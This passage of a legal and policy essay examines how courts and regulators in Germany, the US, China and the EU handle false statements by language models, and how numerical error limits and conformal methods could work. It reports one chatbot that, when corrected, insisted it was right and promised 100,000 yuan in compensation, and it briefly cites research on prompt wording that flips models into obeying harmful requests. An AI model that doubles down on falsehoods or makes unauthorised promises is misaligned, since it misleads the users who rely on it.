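American law gives providers more room for error. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* recounts *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, sued OpenAI for defamation.

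A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. It gave several reasons, each of which would probably have been enough:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and he soon established that the accusation was false.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. The judge refused to treat the release of a model that is known to make mistakes as negligence in itself, because that would amount to liability without fault.
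- As a public figure, Walters also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the possibility, and he could not.
- He had suffered no loss. Riehl never published the accusation.

Differences in the facts and the remedy explain some of the contrast with the Munich case. Riehl was a single sceptical reader, while anyone who typed the publisher's name into Google might have seen the overview. Walters wanted damages, and German law generally requires fault for those too. If he had asked a German court only for an order against repetition, the warnings would have helped OpenAI much less.

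The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a result close to Georgia's. Cai describes how a chatbot gave a student inaccurate information about a university campus. When the student corrected it, the chatbot insisted that it was right and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The student sued for the money. The court held that the promise did not bind the provider because an AI is not a legal person. It treated the chatbot as a service, for which the provider is liable only if at fault, rather than a product subject to strict liability. The court found that the provider was not at fault because it had warned users of the chatbot's limitations and taken measures against hallucination, and that the student had shown no actual harm.

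A provider's general precautions therefore matter in a suit over one statement, even though nobody measures an error rate. In the Georgia case, the judge considered what Riehl himself knew and did as well as the warnings, so the ruling doesn't establish that warnings are always enough. If they were, a provider could avoid liability for every falsehood by adding one line of text.

### Correcting personal data

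The GDPR gives people a right against false statements about them, even when the statements do not harm their reputation. Personal data must be accurate, and the organisation responsible for them must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, taking into account what it uses them for. A person can demand a correction and, if that fails, complain to a data protection authority without hiring a lawyer. Fines for breaching the accuracy principle can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

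In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

A second complaint, which noyb filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was invented, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. The group argued that the false data might still be inside the model.

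These complaints depend partly on what can be corrected. A hospital can change a wrong date in a database, but a language model has no field for Holmen's criminal record. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, and that people can therefore demand corrections to its outputs but not to the model itself. A reliable filter would be enough on that view, but noyb's view is that a filter only hides the error.

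European authorities have been less willing than the Georgia court to accept warnings as sufficient. In May 2024, their joint taskforce on ChatGPT concluded that telling users about possible errors helps prevent misunderstandings but does not satisfy the accuracy principle.

The Italian data protection authority cited inaccurate answers when it temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023. Before lifting the block, it required OpenAI, among other things, to let people have false data about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. But when it fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, it cited the legal basis for training, transparency, an unreported data breach and the lack of age checks. The fine therefore does little to clarify how many false statements the GDPR tolerates. OpenAI said it would appeal. The authority also passed the file to its Irish counterpart, which now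 supervises OpenAI because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin.

### False information as a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

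The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and data. It does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss, so it would help neither Walters nor the Munich publishers.

False information is a difficult case because the directive's preamble states that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice took the same approach to the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

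Suppose the hospital tool writes "no known allergies" for a patient whose record shows a penicillin allergy, and she collapses after an injection. The provider could argue that the software worked and only the information was wrong. That argument seems weak because the software's function is to produce accurate summaries, whereas a printed newspaper still works as a physical object when its advice is wrong. The argument would be stronger for a general chatbot that repeated the horseradish advice from an old article. National courts will have to decide where to draw the line between such cases.

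The directive also makes proof easier. A court can order the provider to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. Providers have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but it would be hard to use for hallucination, which every provider knows about. The provider would do better to argue that doctors expect some errors and check for them. A suit over one summary would then depend partly on the tool's error rate.

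### How much error these rules tolerate

The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that AI Overviews answered 91% of questions correctly. At that rate, a billion answers would include 90 million wrong ones. Even if only one answer in a million contained a defamatory falsehood, a billion answers would defame about 1,000 people. Under the Munich ruling, each of them could demand an injunction, and Google could not defend itself by showing that the other answers were harmless.

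Total liability grows with the number of answers. A careless competitor that defames someone in one answer out of 100, but gives only 10,000 answers, would face 100 claims. The more careful provider would face 1,000 claims even though its error rate is 10,000 times lower, so it would still have an incentive to reduce that rate.

The hospital tool shows how unevenly the rules apply. Of its 20,000 claims, 100 are false, and five of those are severe errors. Assume also that three of the false claims would damage a patient's reputation, for example by inventing a history of drug abuse. Doctors notice three of the severe errors in time, and the other two each injure a patient. If courts applied each rule to medical summaries, the results would be roughly as follows.

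| Rule | False claims it could reach | Main ways to avoid liability |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction, as in Munich | 3 | Proving the claim true |
| Damages, as in *Walters* | 3 or fewer | Reasonable care, effective warnings, no loss |
| GDPR accuracy | 100 | Reasonable steps and prompt correction |
| Product liability | 2 | Showing that the tool was as safe as people may expect |

The GDPR applies most broadly because every claim in the summary is about an identifiable patient. But the hospital would probably owe the duty of accuracy, because it decides why and how to use the records and the provider acts on its instructions. The Munich court did not decide whether a provider has to check statements only after a complaint. If so, the provider would not be liable the first time each false statement appeared.

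### Why individual suits are useful, and what they miss

A lawsuit over one statement focuses on real harm, and the people involved usually know the facts best. The publishers knew which companies they dealt with, and no benchmark of general knowledge would have included the question. The provider also learns from a complaint about an error it might never have found. And no authority has to measure the truthfulness of a whole system or keep an official list of truths, which would raise concerns about free speech.

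However, the system depends on victims finding out. The Aachen doctor learned of the false conviction only because a colleague noticed it. The answers also change from one search to the next, so Pfitzer advises victims to save screenshots with the search term, date and time, which a patient who never sees her summary cannot do.

Going to court is also expensive. Even in Munich, where the publishers won on nearly everything, each had to pay 10% of the court costs. Suppose 1,000 people each lose €10,000 through false statements, but only ten sue successfully. The provider then pays €100,000 in damages for €10 million of harm, so spending €1 million to prevent all of it would cost the provider more than paying the damages. A lawmaker could correct this with higher damages or collective actions, but would have to estimate how many victims never sue.

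Grünecker warns that holding providers responsible for every generated statement could also encourage them to restrict too much content. The easiest way to avoid defaming a person is to say nothing about her, but a provider that blocks her name removes true answers along with the false one. It may also block answers about everyone else with that name.

Many falsehoods injure no identifiable person. If a chatbot repeats a popular misconception about history to a million people, nobody's reputation suffers and nobody has personal data to correct. German unfair-competition law covers some of these cases, because it lets competitors and qualified associations sue over misleading commercial statements without showing that a particular customer lost anything. It is of little use against falsehoods unrelated to selling.

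## Duties to take reasonable steps towards accuracy

A duty to take reasonable steps can apply to falsehoods that harm no particular person. An official can examine how a provider built and tested its system without waiting for a victim to sue. China, the European Union and the United States have each adopted some version of this duty. None of the three set an acceptable level of error in these texts, so providers, technical committees and the officials who draft individual contracts have to decide it.

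### China's move from results to measures

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI services. That July, it and six other agencies issued the final version, the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The translated clauses on accuracy compare as follows.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Must be "true and accurate" | Provider takes "effective measures" to improve accuracy and reliability, based on the type of service |
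| Training data | Provider must be able to guarantee its truth and accuracy | Provider takes effective measures to improve its truth and accuracy |
| False information | Banned | Banned if "false and harmful" |
| After a bad output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | For illegal content: stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities |
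| If the provider refuses to correct a breach and no other law sets the penalty | Suspension or termination of the service, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension of the service |

The draft imposed a duty of result that no provider of a general chatbot could have met. Even the hospital tool, which gets only 0.5% of its claims wrong, would have breached it 100 times in 1,000 summaries.

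The final wording requires providers to improve accuracy but does not set a level they must reach. If a provider cuts its error rate from 40% to 30%, it has improved accuracy, and the measures do not make clear whether it must then reach 20%. The steps a provider takes must be "effective", so a step that makes no difference to accuracy would not qualify, and an official could reasonably demand figures from before and after. The wording also refers to the type of service, which allows officials to expect more of a medical chatbot than of one that writes poems. But the measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a tool that only hospital doctors use would probably not be covered.

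The Hangzhou case about the university campus fits this approach, since the provider's measures against hallucination helped it to win.

### An "appropriate" level of accuracy in the EU

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants and many that count as medical devices. Providers must also declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

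This wording describes a result, but the Act does not define "appropriate". Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against predefined metrics and thresholds that suit its purpose, so in practice the provider proposes its own limit. The hospital tool makes errors in 0.5% of its claims and 8% of its summaries, so it would pass with a limit of 1% of claims and fail with a limit of 5% of summaries. A supervisory authority could reject the provider's choice, but it would have to argue that the limit was inappropriate without a number in the law to support it.

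The tool may not be high-risk. That depends mainly on whether EU law treats it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which depends largely on the purpose its provider declares. General chatbots mostly fall outside Article 15 too. As Wachter and colleagues pointed out, the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and, for the most powerful models, to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but it does not require truthful output.

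Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety laws, including those on medical devices. The regulation cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. It also allows the European Commission to limit the accuracy duty for particular products if product-safety law already protects people equally well.

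Products already on the market get a further exemption. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same product without complying, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A provider could therefore launch the hospital tool in July 2028 and keep selling it to private hospitals for years. Replacing its language model with a more accurate one might end the exemption, so the rule could discourage the kind of improvement Article 15 is meant to produce.

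### The missing accuracy standard

A provider that follows an officially recognised technical standard is presumed to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy among the subjects on which the Commission has requested standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies.

Progress on accuracy standards has been slow. In May 2025 the German standards institute, DIN, opened a project for a joint standard on accuracy and robustness, which its *AI trustworthiness framework* describes. Accuracy now has a separate draft, prEN 18229-4, but DIN began work on it only on 4 August 2026. The official Luxembourg list for July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), includes a published European standard for quality management under the AI Act but none for accuracy in general, so providers cannot yet look up how accurate their products should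 be. An international standard on evaluating the accuracy of systems that process language was also still in development.

According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft standard is not specific to any sector. The finished standard will have to suit both recruitment software and medical software, so it is unlikely to set a single error rate. It will more likely explain how to choose a metric and justify a level of accuracy.

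To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final vote if the public enquiry has a positive outcome. They would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. If the accuracy draft takes this route, an objection that it is too vague might not affect the version providers first use.

### "Truth-seeking" in American procurement

The American federal text with the strongest language about truth is a purchasing rule. In July 2025, President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* set two principles for language models that federal agencies buy: truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. On 11 December 2025, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply them in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

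Under the memo's truth-seeking principle, models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must also prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. On its own, the requirement to be truthful is as strict as the one in the Chinese draft, but the rest of the memo makes it closer to a duty to supply documents and correct problems.

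The memo covers any language model that an agency procures, including one inside another product, but not national security systems. If a hospital of the Department of Veterans Affairs bought the summary tool, the contract would have to include terms on both principles. (Vought gives a similar example, a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, and notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more there than neutrality.) The hospital would have to request four things from the vendor:

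- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which an email inbox is enough.

None of these has to contain an error rate. Cards often include benchmark scores, but the memo does not prescribe a test or a minimum score.

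If the planned use calls for it, an agency may request more, including what the developer did in training to make outputs factual and how the model's standing instructions deal with incomplete or contradictory information. It may also request benchmark scores for honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. The memo discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that training produces. The hospital would learn little about summaries of patient records from a score on general questions, so it would have to specify a more relevant test itself.

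Under the memo, agencies should include a clause stating that the requirements are material to the vendor's eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract for default if the vendor "refuses to take corrective action in identified cases of noncompliance". Suppose the hospital reports all 100 false claims and the provider adjusts the tool. The provider has not refused to take corrective action, even if the next 1,000 summaries contain another 100 false claims.

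Materiality could also matter under the False Claims Act, which the memo does not mention. A company that knowingly misrepresents its compliance with a material requirement to get paid can owe the government triple damages. Calling a requirement material in the contract helps show that it is, but does not settle the question, as the Supreme Court held in 2016. The Act could therefore create serious liability for a provider that invents its benchmark scores, but not for one that honestly reports bad scores and sells the tool anyway.

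Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the director of the Office of Management and Budget decides otherwise.

### How the Energy Department applies the memo

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May 2026, includes a ready-made contract clause that is stricter than the memo in some places and more lenient in others.

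| Subject | M-26-04 | Energy Department clause |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Models "shall be truthful" | The system is "oriented toward" factual, grounded and accurate outputs, with documented limitations |
| Precautions | Agency may request information about them | Contractor warrants "reasonably designed processes", including benchmarks and safeguards against hallucination |
| Accuracy tests | Agency may request scores | Contractor re-verifies compliance every year and supplies accuracy results on request |
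| Errors that require action | "Identified cases of noncompliance" | "Repeated or systemic" inaccurate or misleading outputs, after notice |
| Grounds for termination | Vendor refuses to correct | Contractor fails to cure a material breach within a set period |

Under this clause, the department can withhold payment or terminate the contract if the contractor does not cure a breach within the cure period. To cure it, the contractor must carry out, not just promise, a corrective plan that the department accepts. The plan can include updated documentation, and the clause does not require it to bring errors below any level. For the hospital tool, the plan might combine some retraining with a warning that summaries are less reliable for patients with long records.

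The letter also tells contracting officers to include "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" in solicitations, but doesn't suggest any. An officer who wrote one into a contract would be adding a duty of result to the clause's duty of effort. An officer with no expertise in language models might easily copy a figure from the vendor's brochure.

For now, the department is not applying the policy to the contracts under which outside organisations run its national laboratories. It found the policy too complicated to apply to research and development without further guidance.

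### The proposed duty to minimise careless speech

Wachter and colleagues would go further and impose a legal duty on the providers of all language models, whether general or specialised. Its target is "careless speech", which they define as an answer to a factual prompt that an average user would reasonably take as true and that has at least one of these defects:

- a false or invented statement
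- reliance on a single viewpoint or school of thought
- missing context
- no sign of uncertainty where there should be one
- no references
- references that do not come from the text they cite
- an inaccurate summary of a source.

Wachter and colleagues worry less about obvious hallucinations than about small errors and oversimplifications that only an expert would notice. Each of these does little harm, but the harm could add up. Majority views may crowd out minority ones, and generated errors may enter the training data of later models. Individual lawsuits cannot deal with such gradual harm, because nobody can point to a particular loss. Wachter and colleagues don't expect voluntary measures to be enough either, since providers design models to be helpful and convincing, and truthfulness is only one aim among many.

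The duty would require providers to take steps to align their models with "ground truth", meaning reliable sources, and to draw on a diverse and representative range of them. Providers would have to report to public institutions and civil society on how they did this, and involve the public on contentious subjects. One objection is that somebody would have to decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues reply that no single public or private body should do so. They are concerned with how a system investigates and justifies its claims, not with forcing it to agree with an official body of knowledge. They also argue that the harm to society justifies the burden on business, much as it does in environmental protection.

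The proposal covers falsehoods that other laws miss, but its breadth would make compliance hard to judge. Every summary leaves something out, so a strict official could call all 1,000 hospital summaries careless, not just the 80 that contain a false claim. Wachter and colleagues concede that observers can justifiably disagree about whether an output is careless. They also think language models inevitably produce careless speech because of how they work, so a duty to "minimise" it cannot require providers to eliminate it. They do not specify how much providers must reduce it.

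A demand for diverse sources could also make answers less accurate where nearly all the good evidence supports one side, although they propose it mainly for established debates. The harm to society is still largely a prediction, and they wrote in 2024 that a full account of it was impossible at that stage.

Existing law offers little basis for a general duty to take reasonable steps towards accuracy, so creating one would probably require new legislation. Perhaps the best starting point is a 2013 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held Google responsible for autocomplete suggestions that linked a businessman with fraud and Scientology. But Google had to act only after a complaint, and the case was about reputation. A Munich court has since gone further by treating generated text as Google's own, but that case was also about reputation.

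### What a provider's files can prove

Duties of effort take relatively little work to enforce. An official can find out that the provider never tested the hospital tool just by asking for the test reports, even before any hospital uses it, whereas graders have to compare thousands of claims with patients' records to estimate the tool's error rate. Legislators also don't have to rewrite the law whenever methods improve. In 2023, "effective measures" might have meant connecting a model to a search engine, and in 2026 they might also include having a second model check every claim.

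But a file of the provider's precautions doesn't show how well they worked. The legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested still hallucinated often, although their vendors had taken the well-known precaution of connecting them to legal databases. With some test reports and a list of known limitations, the vendors could probably have satisfied a clause about "reasonably designed processes".

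An official who looks only at files could even punish the company with the more accurate tool. Suppose one provider has thorough records and its tool gets 0.5% of claims wrong, while a competitor has no records and its tool gets 0.1% wrong. The official would find only the competitor in breach. There is a case for this result, because the competitor may have been lucky and cannot know whether its next version will be worse, but patients would still be safer with its current version.

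### How much effort is reasonable

In an American case of 1947 about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. None of the Chinese, European or American texts on AI adopts his test, but it gives "reasonable steps" a definite meaning. Applied to errors, a provider must take a step if:

$$\text{cost of the step} < \text{errors prevented} \times \text{average harm per error}$$

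The hospital tool makes five severe errors in 1,000 summaries, and two of them injure a patient. If each injury costs €25,000, a severe error costs €10,000 on average. If a nurse could catch half of the severe errors by comparing every summary with the record, at €15 per summary, the checks would cost €15,000 and prevent €25,000 of harm. The provider should therefore pay for them, although 2.5 severe errors per 1,000 summaries would remain.

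Now suppose somebody invents an automatic check that costs €0.50 per summary and catches four of the five severe errors. It prevents €40,000 of harm for €500, so it becomes compulsory. The nurse would then have only a half chance of catching the one remaining error, which would prevent €5,000 of harm on average and no longer justify her cost. The tolerated rate falls from 2.5 severe errors per 1,000 summaries to one without any change in the law.

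The result depends heavily on the value placed on an injury. If each injury is valued at €100,000, a severe error costs €40,000 on average, and the half an error that the nurse catches saves €20,000. The provider would then have to pay for both checks. A duty of effort therefore implies a tolerable error rate, but that rate is implicit in assumptions about costs and harm that a provider may never write down.

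A regulator could require the provider to submit this calculation along with its test results. The provider would first have to measure how many errors the tool makes and how many each check catches. It could still choose its own methods, but the regulator would see how many errors remained and could challenge its reasons for leaving them.

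## Maximum error rates

A legislature can set the tolerated error rate openly by writing a number into the rule. The hospital tool's provider would then have to keep severe errors below, say, 1% of summaries, and a court would not need to ask whether its precautions were reasonable. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, compared AI regulation in the European Union, China and the United States and found no major framework that defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. They propose that a public authority first fix the acceptable probability of failure and the range of uses it covers, and that engineers then test whether a system stays within those limits. This keeps the value judgement about acceptable risk out of the technical assessment, where few people would notice it.

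### How a numerical limit works

For the hospital tool, a limit would involve four steps.

1. The rule defines an error and the population of uses. An error might be a summary with at least one severe falsehood, and the population might be all the summaries that the tool writes for adult patients in one year. (The choice of total matters, since the tool gets 0.5% of claims wrong but 8% of summaries.)
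2. Someone draws a random sample from that population.
3. Graders check each summary in the sample and count the errors.
4. A decision rule, fixed in advance, turns the count into a pass or a fail.

The population has to include the ways people actually use the system. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in wording switched leading models between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. If factual errors are similarly sensitive to wording, a test that uses only standard prompts could miss many of them.

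China already has a numerical limit on risky answers from models, though mostly for risks other than untruth. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks, which range from subversion to defamation. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a bank of at least 2,000. For accuracy in general, the provider only has to use technical measures that reduce errors, and the assessor looks for those measures in the provider's documents.

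Some falsehoods count towards the 90%. The 31 risks include "false and harmful information" and, for services such as medical information, content that grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge. But the question bank needs only 20 questions on that last risk, so a medical chatbot could get all 20 wrong in a bank of 2,000 and lose just one percentage point.

The Chinese standard also limits refusals, and a duty of truthfulness could do the same. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a provider can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

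### What a clean sample proves

Suppose graders check $n$ summaries and find no severe error. The true rate could still be above zero, because the sample may have been lucky. If the true rate is $p$ and the summaries are independent, the chance of a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

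The work therefore grows in proportion as the limit falls. If a clinician needs ten minutes to compare a summary with the record, the cheapest possible proof takes this long:

| Limit to prove | Summaries needed, all clean | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 hours |

Checking the 300,000 summaries in the last row would take one person nearly 30 years of full-time work. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, advertised the rate in that row for severe errors in its hospital summaries. If the sample contained a single error, the number of summaries needed would rise to about 474,000.

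These figures assume independent trials, but claims in the same summary are not independent. If the software loads the wrong patient's file, all 20 claims may be false. In the worst case, where the claims in a summary are always all true or all false, 300 error-free claims from 15 summaries count as only 15 trials. The upper bound is then about 18% instead of 1%. The safest approach is to sample whole summaries from many different patients.

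*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also warns that confidence bounds are sensitive to independence assumptions and biased data. Yet its worked example accepts a system simply because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the limit of 0.25. If that score were an error rate based on nine errors in 50 outputs, the upper confidence bound would be about 0.29, so the results would not show that the system met the limit.

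Levy and Perl's test estimates how often small random changes to an input would make a system misclassify it, which is narrower than truthfulness. They keep the number of samples small by assuming that certain confidence scores follow a bell curve, at least after a mathematical adjustment, but they concede that this is not always true. Counting errors in a random sample takes more work but does not require this assumption.

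### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof can matter as much as the limit. Suppose the limit is 1% and graders check 1,000 summaries. A system with a true error rate of $p$ makes $\lambda = 1000p$ errors on average, and the Poisson approximation gives its chance of making at most $c$:

$$P(\text{at most } c \text{ errors}) = \sum_{k=0}^{c} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

Under the simplest rule, a system passes if it makes at most ten errors in a sample of 1,000, or 1%. A system with a true error rate of exactly 1% passes 58% of the time, so the result for a system near the limit is largely a matter of chance.

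If the provider must prove with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1%, it may make at most four errors. A system at exactly 1% would make four or fewer only 3% of the time, but five or fewer 7% of the time, which is too often. If the regulator must instead prove that the rate is above 1%, the provider may make up to 15. The chances of passing are:

| True error rate | Regulator must prove a breach (up to 15 errors) | Simple count (up to 10) | Provider must prove compliance (up to 4) |
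|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 95% |
| 0.5% | nearly 100% | 99% | 44% |
| 1% | 95% | 58% | 3% |
| 2% | 16% | 1% | nearly 0% |

A system with half the permitted error rate would fail more than half the time if its provider had to prove compliance. A system with twice the permitted rate would pass about one time in six if the regulator had to prove a breach. The hospital tool, with five severe errors in 1,000 summaries, passes on a simple count. It narrowly fails if its provider has the burden of proof, because the upper bound on its error rate is 1.05%, just above the limit.

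A larger sample makes an accurate system more likely to pass. With 3,000 summaries, a provider that has to prove compliance may make up to 20 errors, and a system with a 0.5% error rate passes 92% of the time. Its provider therefore has a reason to pay for more testing, while the provider of a system with a 2% error rate gains nothing from it.

It seems reasonable to place the burden of proof on a provider that asks permission to sell a product that can injure people, and on a regulator that wants to impose a fine. Under a 1% limit, the provider would then have to show that its error rate is below 1%, and the regulator that it is above 1%. If a tool made eight severe errors in 1,000 summaries, the test would not firmly establish either, so a hospital might refuse to buy the tool even though a regulator could not penalise anyone for selling it.

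### Packaged goods as a working model

European law has set tolerances of this kind for packaged goods for half a century. Filling machines are never exact, so if every 500 g bag of rice had to hold at least 500 g, packers would have to overfill nearly all of them. The rules in Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 20 January 1976* (1976), as later amended, cover packages from 5 g to 10 kg (or 5 ml to 10 litres) that carry the "℮" mark, the packer's guarantee of the quantity. They work at three levels:

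- On average, packages must contain at least the stated quantity.
- Only a small share may fall short by more than a set tolerance, which is 15 g for a 500 g bag.
- No package that falls short by more than twice the tolerance may carry the mark.

The directive does not state the small share as a percentage. In its *Guidance on Controls by Competent Departments on "℮" marked Prepackages* (2012), WELMEC, an association of European measurement authorities, inferred a figure of 2.5% from the number of short packages that the official test accepts. British advice for traders, such as Pembrokeshire County Council's *Packaged goods*, also gives 2.5% as the general limit.

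The official test shows how a legislature can write a decision rule into law. For a batch of more than 3,200 packages, inspectors weigh 80. They accept the batch if no more than three fall short by more than the tolerance, and reject it if seven or more do. If four to six do, they weigh another 80 and accept the batch if the total across both samples is no more than eight. A batch in which 2.5% of packages fall short by more than the tolerance passes about 98% of the time. At 5% it passes about 65% of the time, and at 10% about 4%.

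The packer therefore gets the benefit of the doubt. The check on the average also favors the packer, because one whose true average is exactly right fails only about once in 200 batches. This makes sense for rice, where a slightly short bag costs a customer a few cents.

The directive also allows a weaker test when testing is expensive. If inspectors have to ruin packages to measure them, they check only 20 and accept one bad package. A batch in which 10% of packages are too short then passes about 39% of the time. Checking medical summaries is also expensive, but a regulator should hesitate to save money this way because a missed error can injure someone.

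The directive also limits measurement error to one-fifth of the tolerance. Under a similar rule, a 1% limit on false claims would require graders to misjudge no more than about 0.2% of claims. The disputed answers in TruthfulQA suggest that many existing tests are much less accurate than that.

American rules differ in form but have a similar effect. According to *Net Contents of Packaged Goods FAQs*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the rules officially allow no tolerance but permit reasonable variations that are unavoidable in good manufacturing practice. The permitted error therefore depends on what a careful manufacturer can achieve. A sample must still meet one requirement for the average and another for individual packages.

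The three European levels could apply to the hospital tool as follows. The limits are invented, and the results are simple counts with no allowance for chance.

| Level | 500 g bag of rice | Limit for summaries | The hospital tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | At least 500 g | At most 1% of claims are false | 0.5%, passes |
| Small share | About 2.5% may hold less than 485 g | At most 2.5% of summaries have two or more false claims | At most 2%, passes |
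| Floor | None below 470 g | No summary has a severe error | Five do, fails |

(The 100 false claims are spread over 80 summaries, so at most 20 summaries can have more than one.)

No practical sample can prove that a product never makes a severe error, so the floor has to work differently from the other two levels. Under the directive, a package below the floor may not carry the mark, but the rest of the batch can still pass. Similarly, a law could treat each severe error as a breach that the provider must correct and pay for, but let the product stay on the market if it meets the other two limits.

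The comparison with rice has limits. In a medical summary, 19 correct claims do not make up for an invented allergy the way a 510 g bag of rice makes up for a 490 g one. The average is therefore a weaker measure of safety in medical summaries than of value for money in packaged food, and the floor matters more. A packer can also run every bag over an automatic scale, but no machine checks claims as reliably.

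### Removing doubtful claims

If a system makes too many errors, the provider can delete the claims that are most likely to be false. Conformal methods do this with a statistical guarantee: they delete claims until a chosen share of outputs, such as 90%, contains no error at all. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted the idea to long answers. For the hospital tool, their method would work like this:

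1. Graders mark every claim in 99 past summaries as true or false.
2. A model gives each claim a confidence score, for example by writing the summary five more times and counting how often the claim recurs.
3. For each of the 99 summaries, the provider finds the lowest cut-off score at which all the remaining claims are true.
4. It sorts these 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and adopts the 90th.
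5. In every new summary, the software deletes all claims that score below the adopted cut-off.

A new summary also has a lowest safe cut-off, although nobody knows it. If the summary comes from the same source as the other 99, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that the adopted cut-off is high enough. In general, with $n$ graded summaries and a tolerated share $\alpha$ of outputs with an error, the provider adopts the cut-off with rank

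$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. This works for any model and any way of scoring claims. Poor scores don't break the guarantee, but they make the software delete more true claims.

The proof assumes that the graders are right and that the graded and future summaries are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information, as with cards from a shuffled deck. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of graded examples, so one provider's set can give a worse result. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 examples at random, using half to set the cut-off and the other half to measure the result. The share of error-free answers varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, which they expect to shrink with more examples.

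Conformal methods still require large samples when the error limit is strict. The provider needs at least 99 graded summaries to promise that at most 1% of summaries contain an error, and at least 99,999 to promise that at most one in 100,000 does.

### What the deletions cost

Meeting the guarantee means deleting some of an answer's content. In Mohri and Hashimoto's test on short biographies by GPT-4, most of the original answers contained an error. Their method raised the share of error-free answers to about 80% by deleting around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and deleted about a quarter of the claims.

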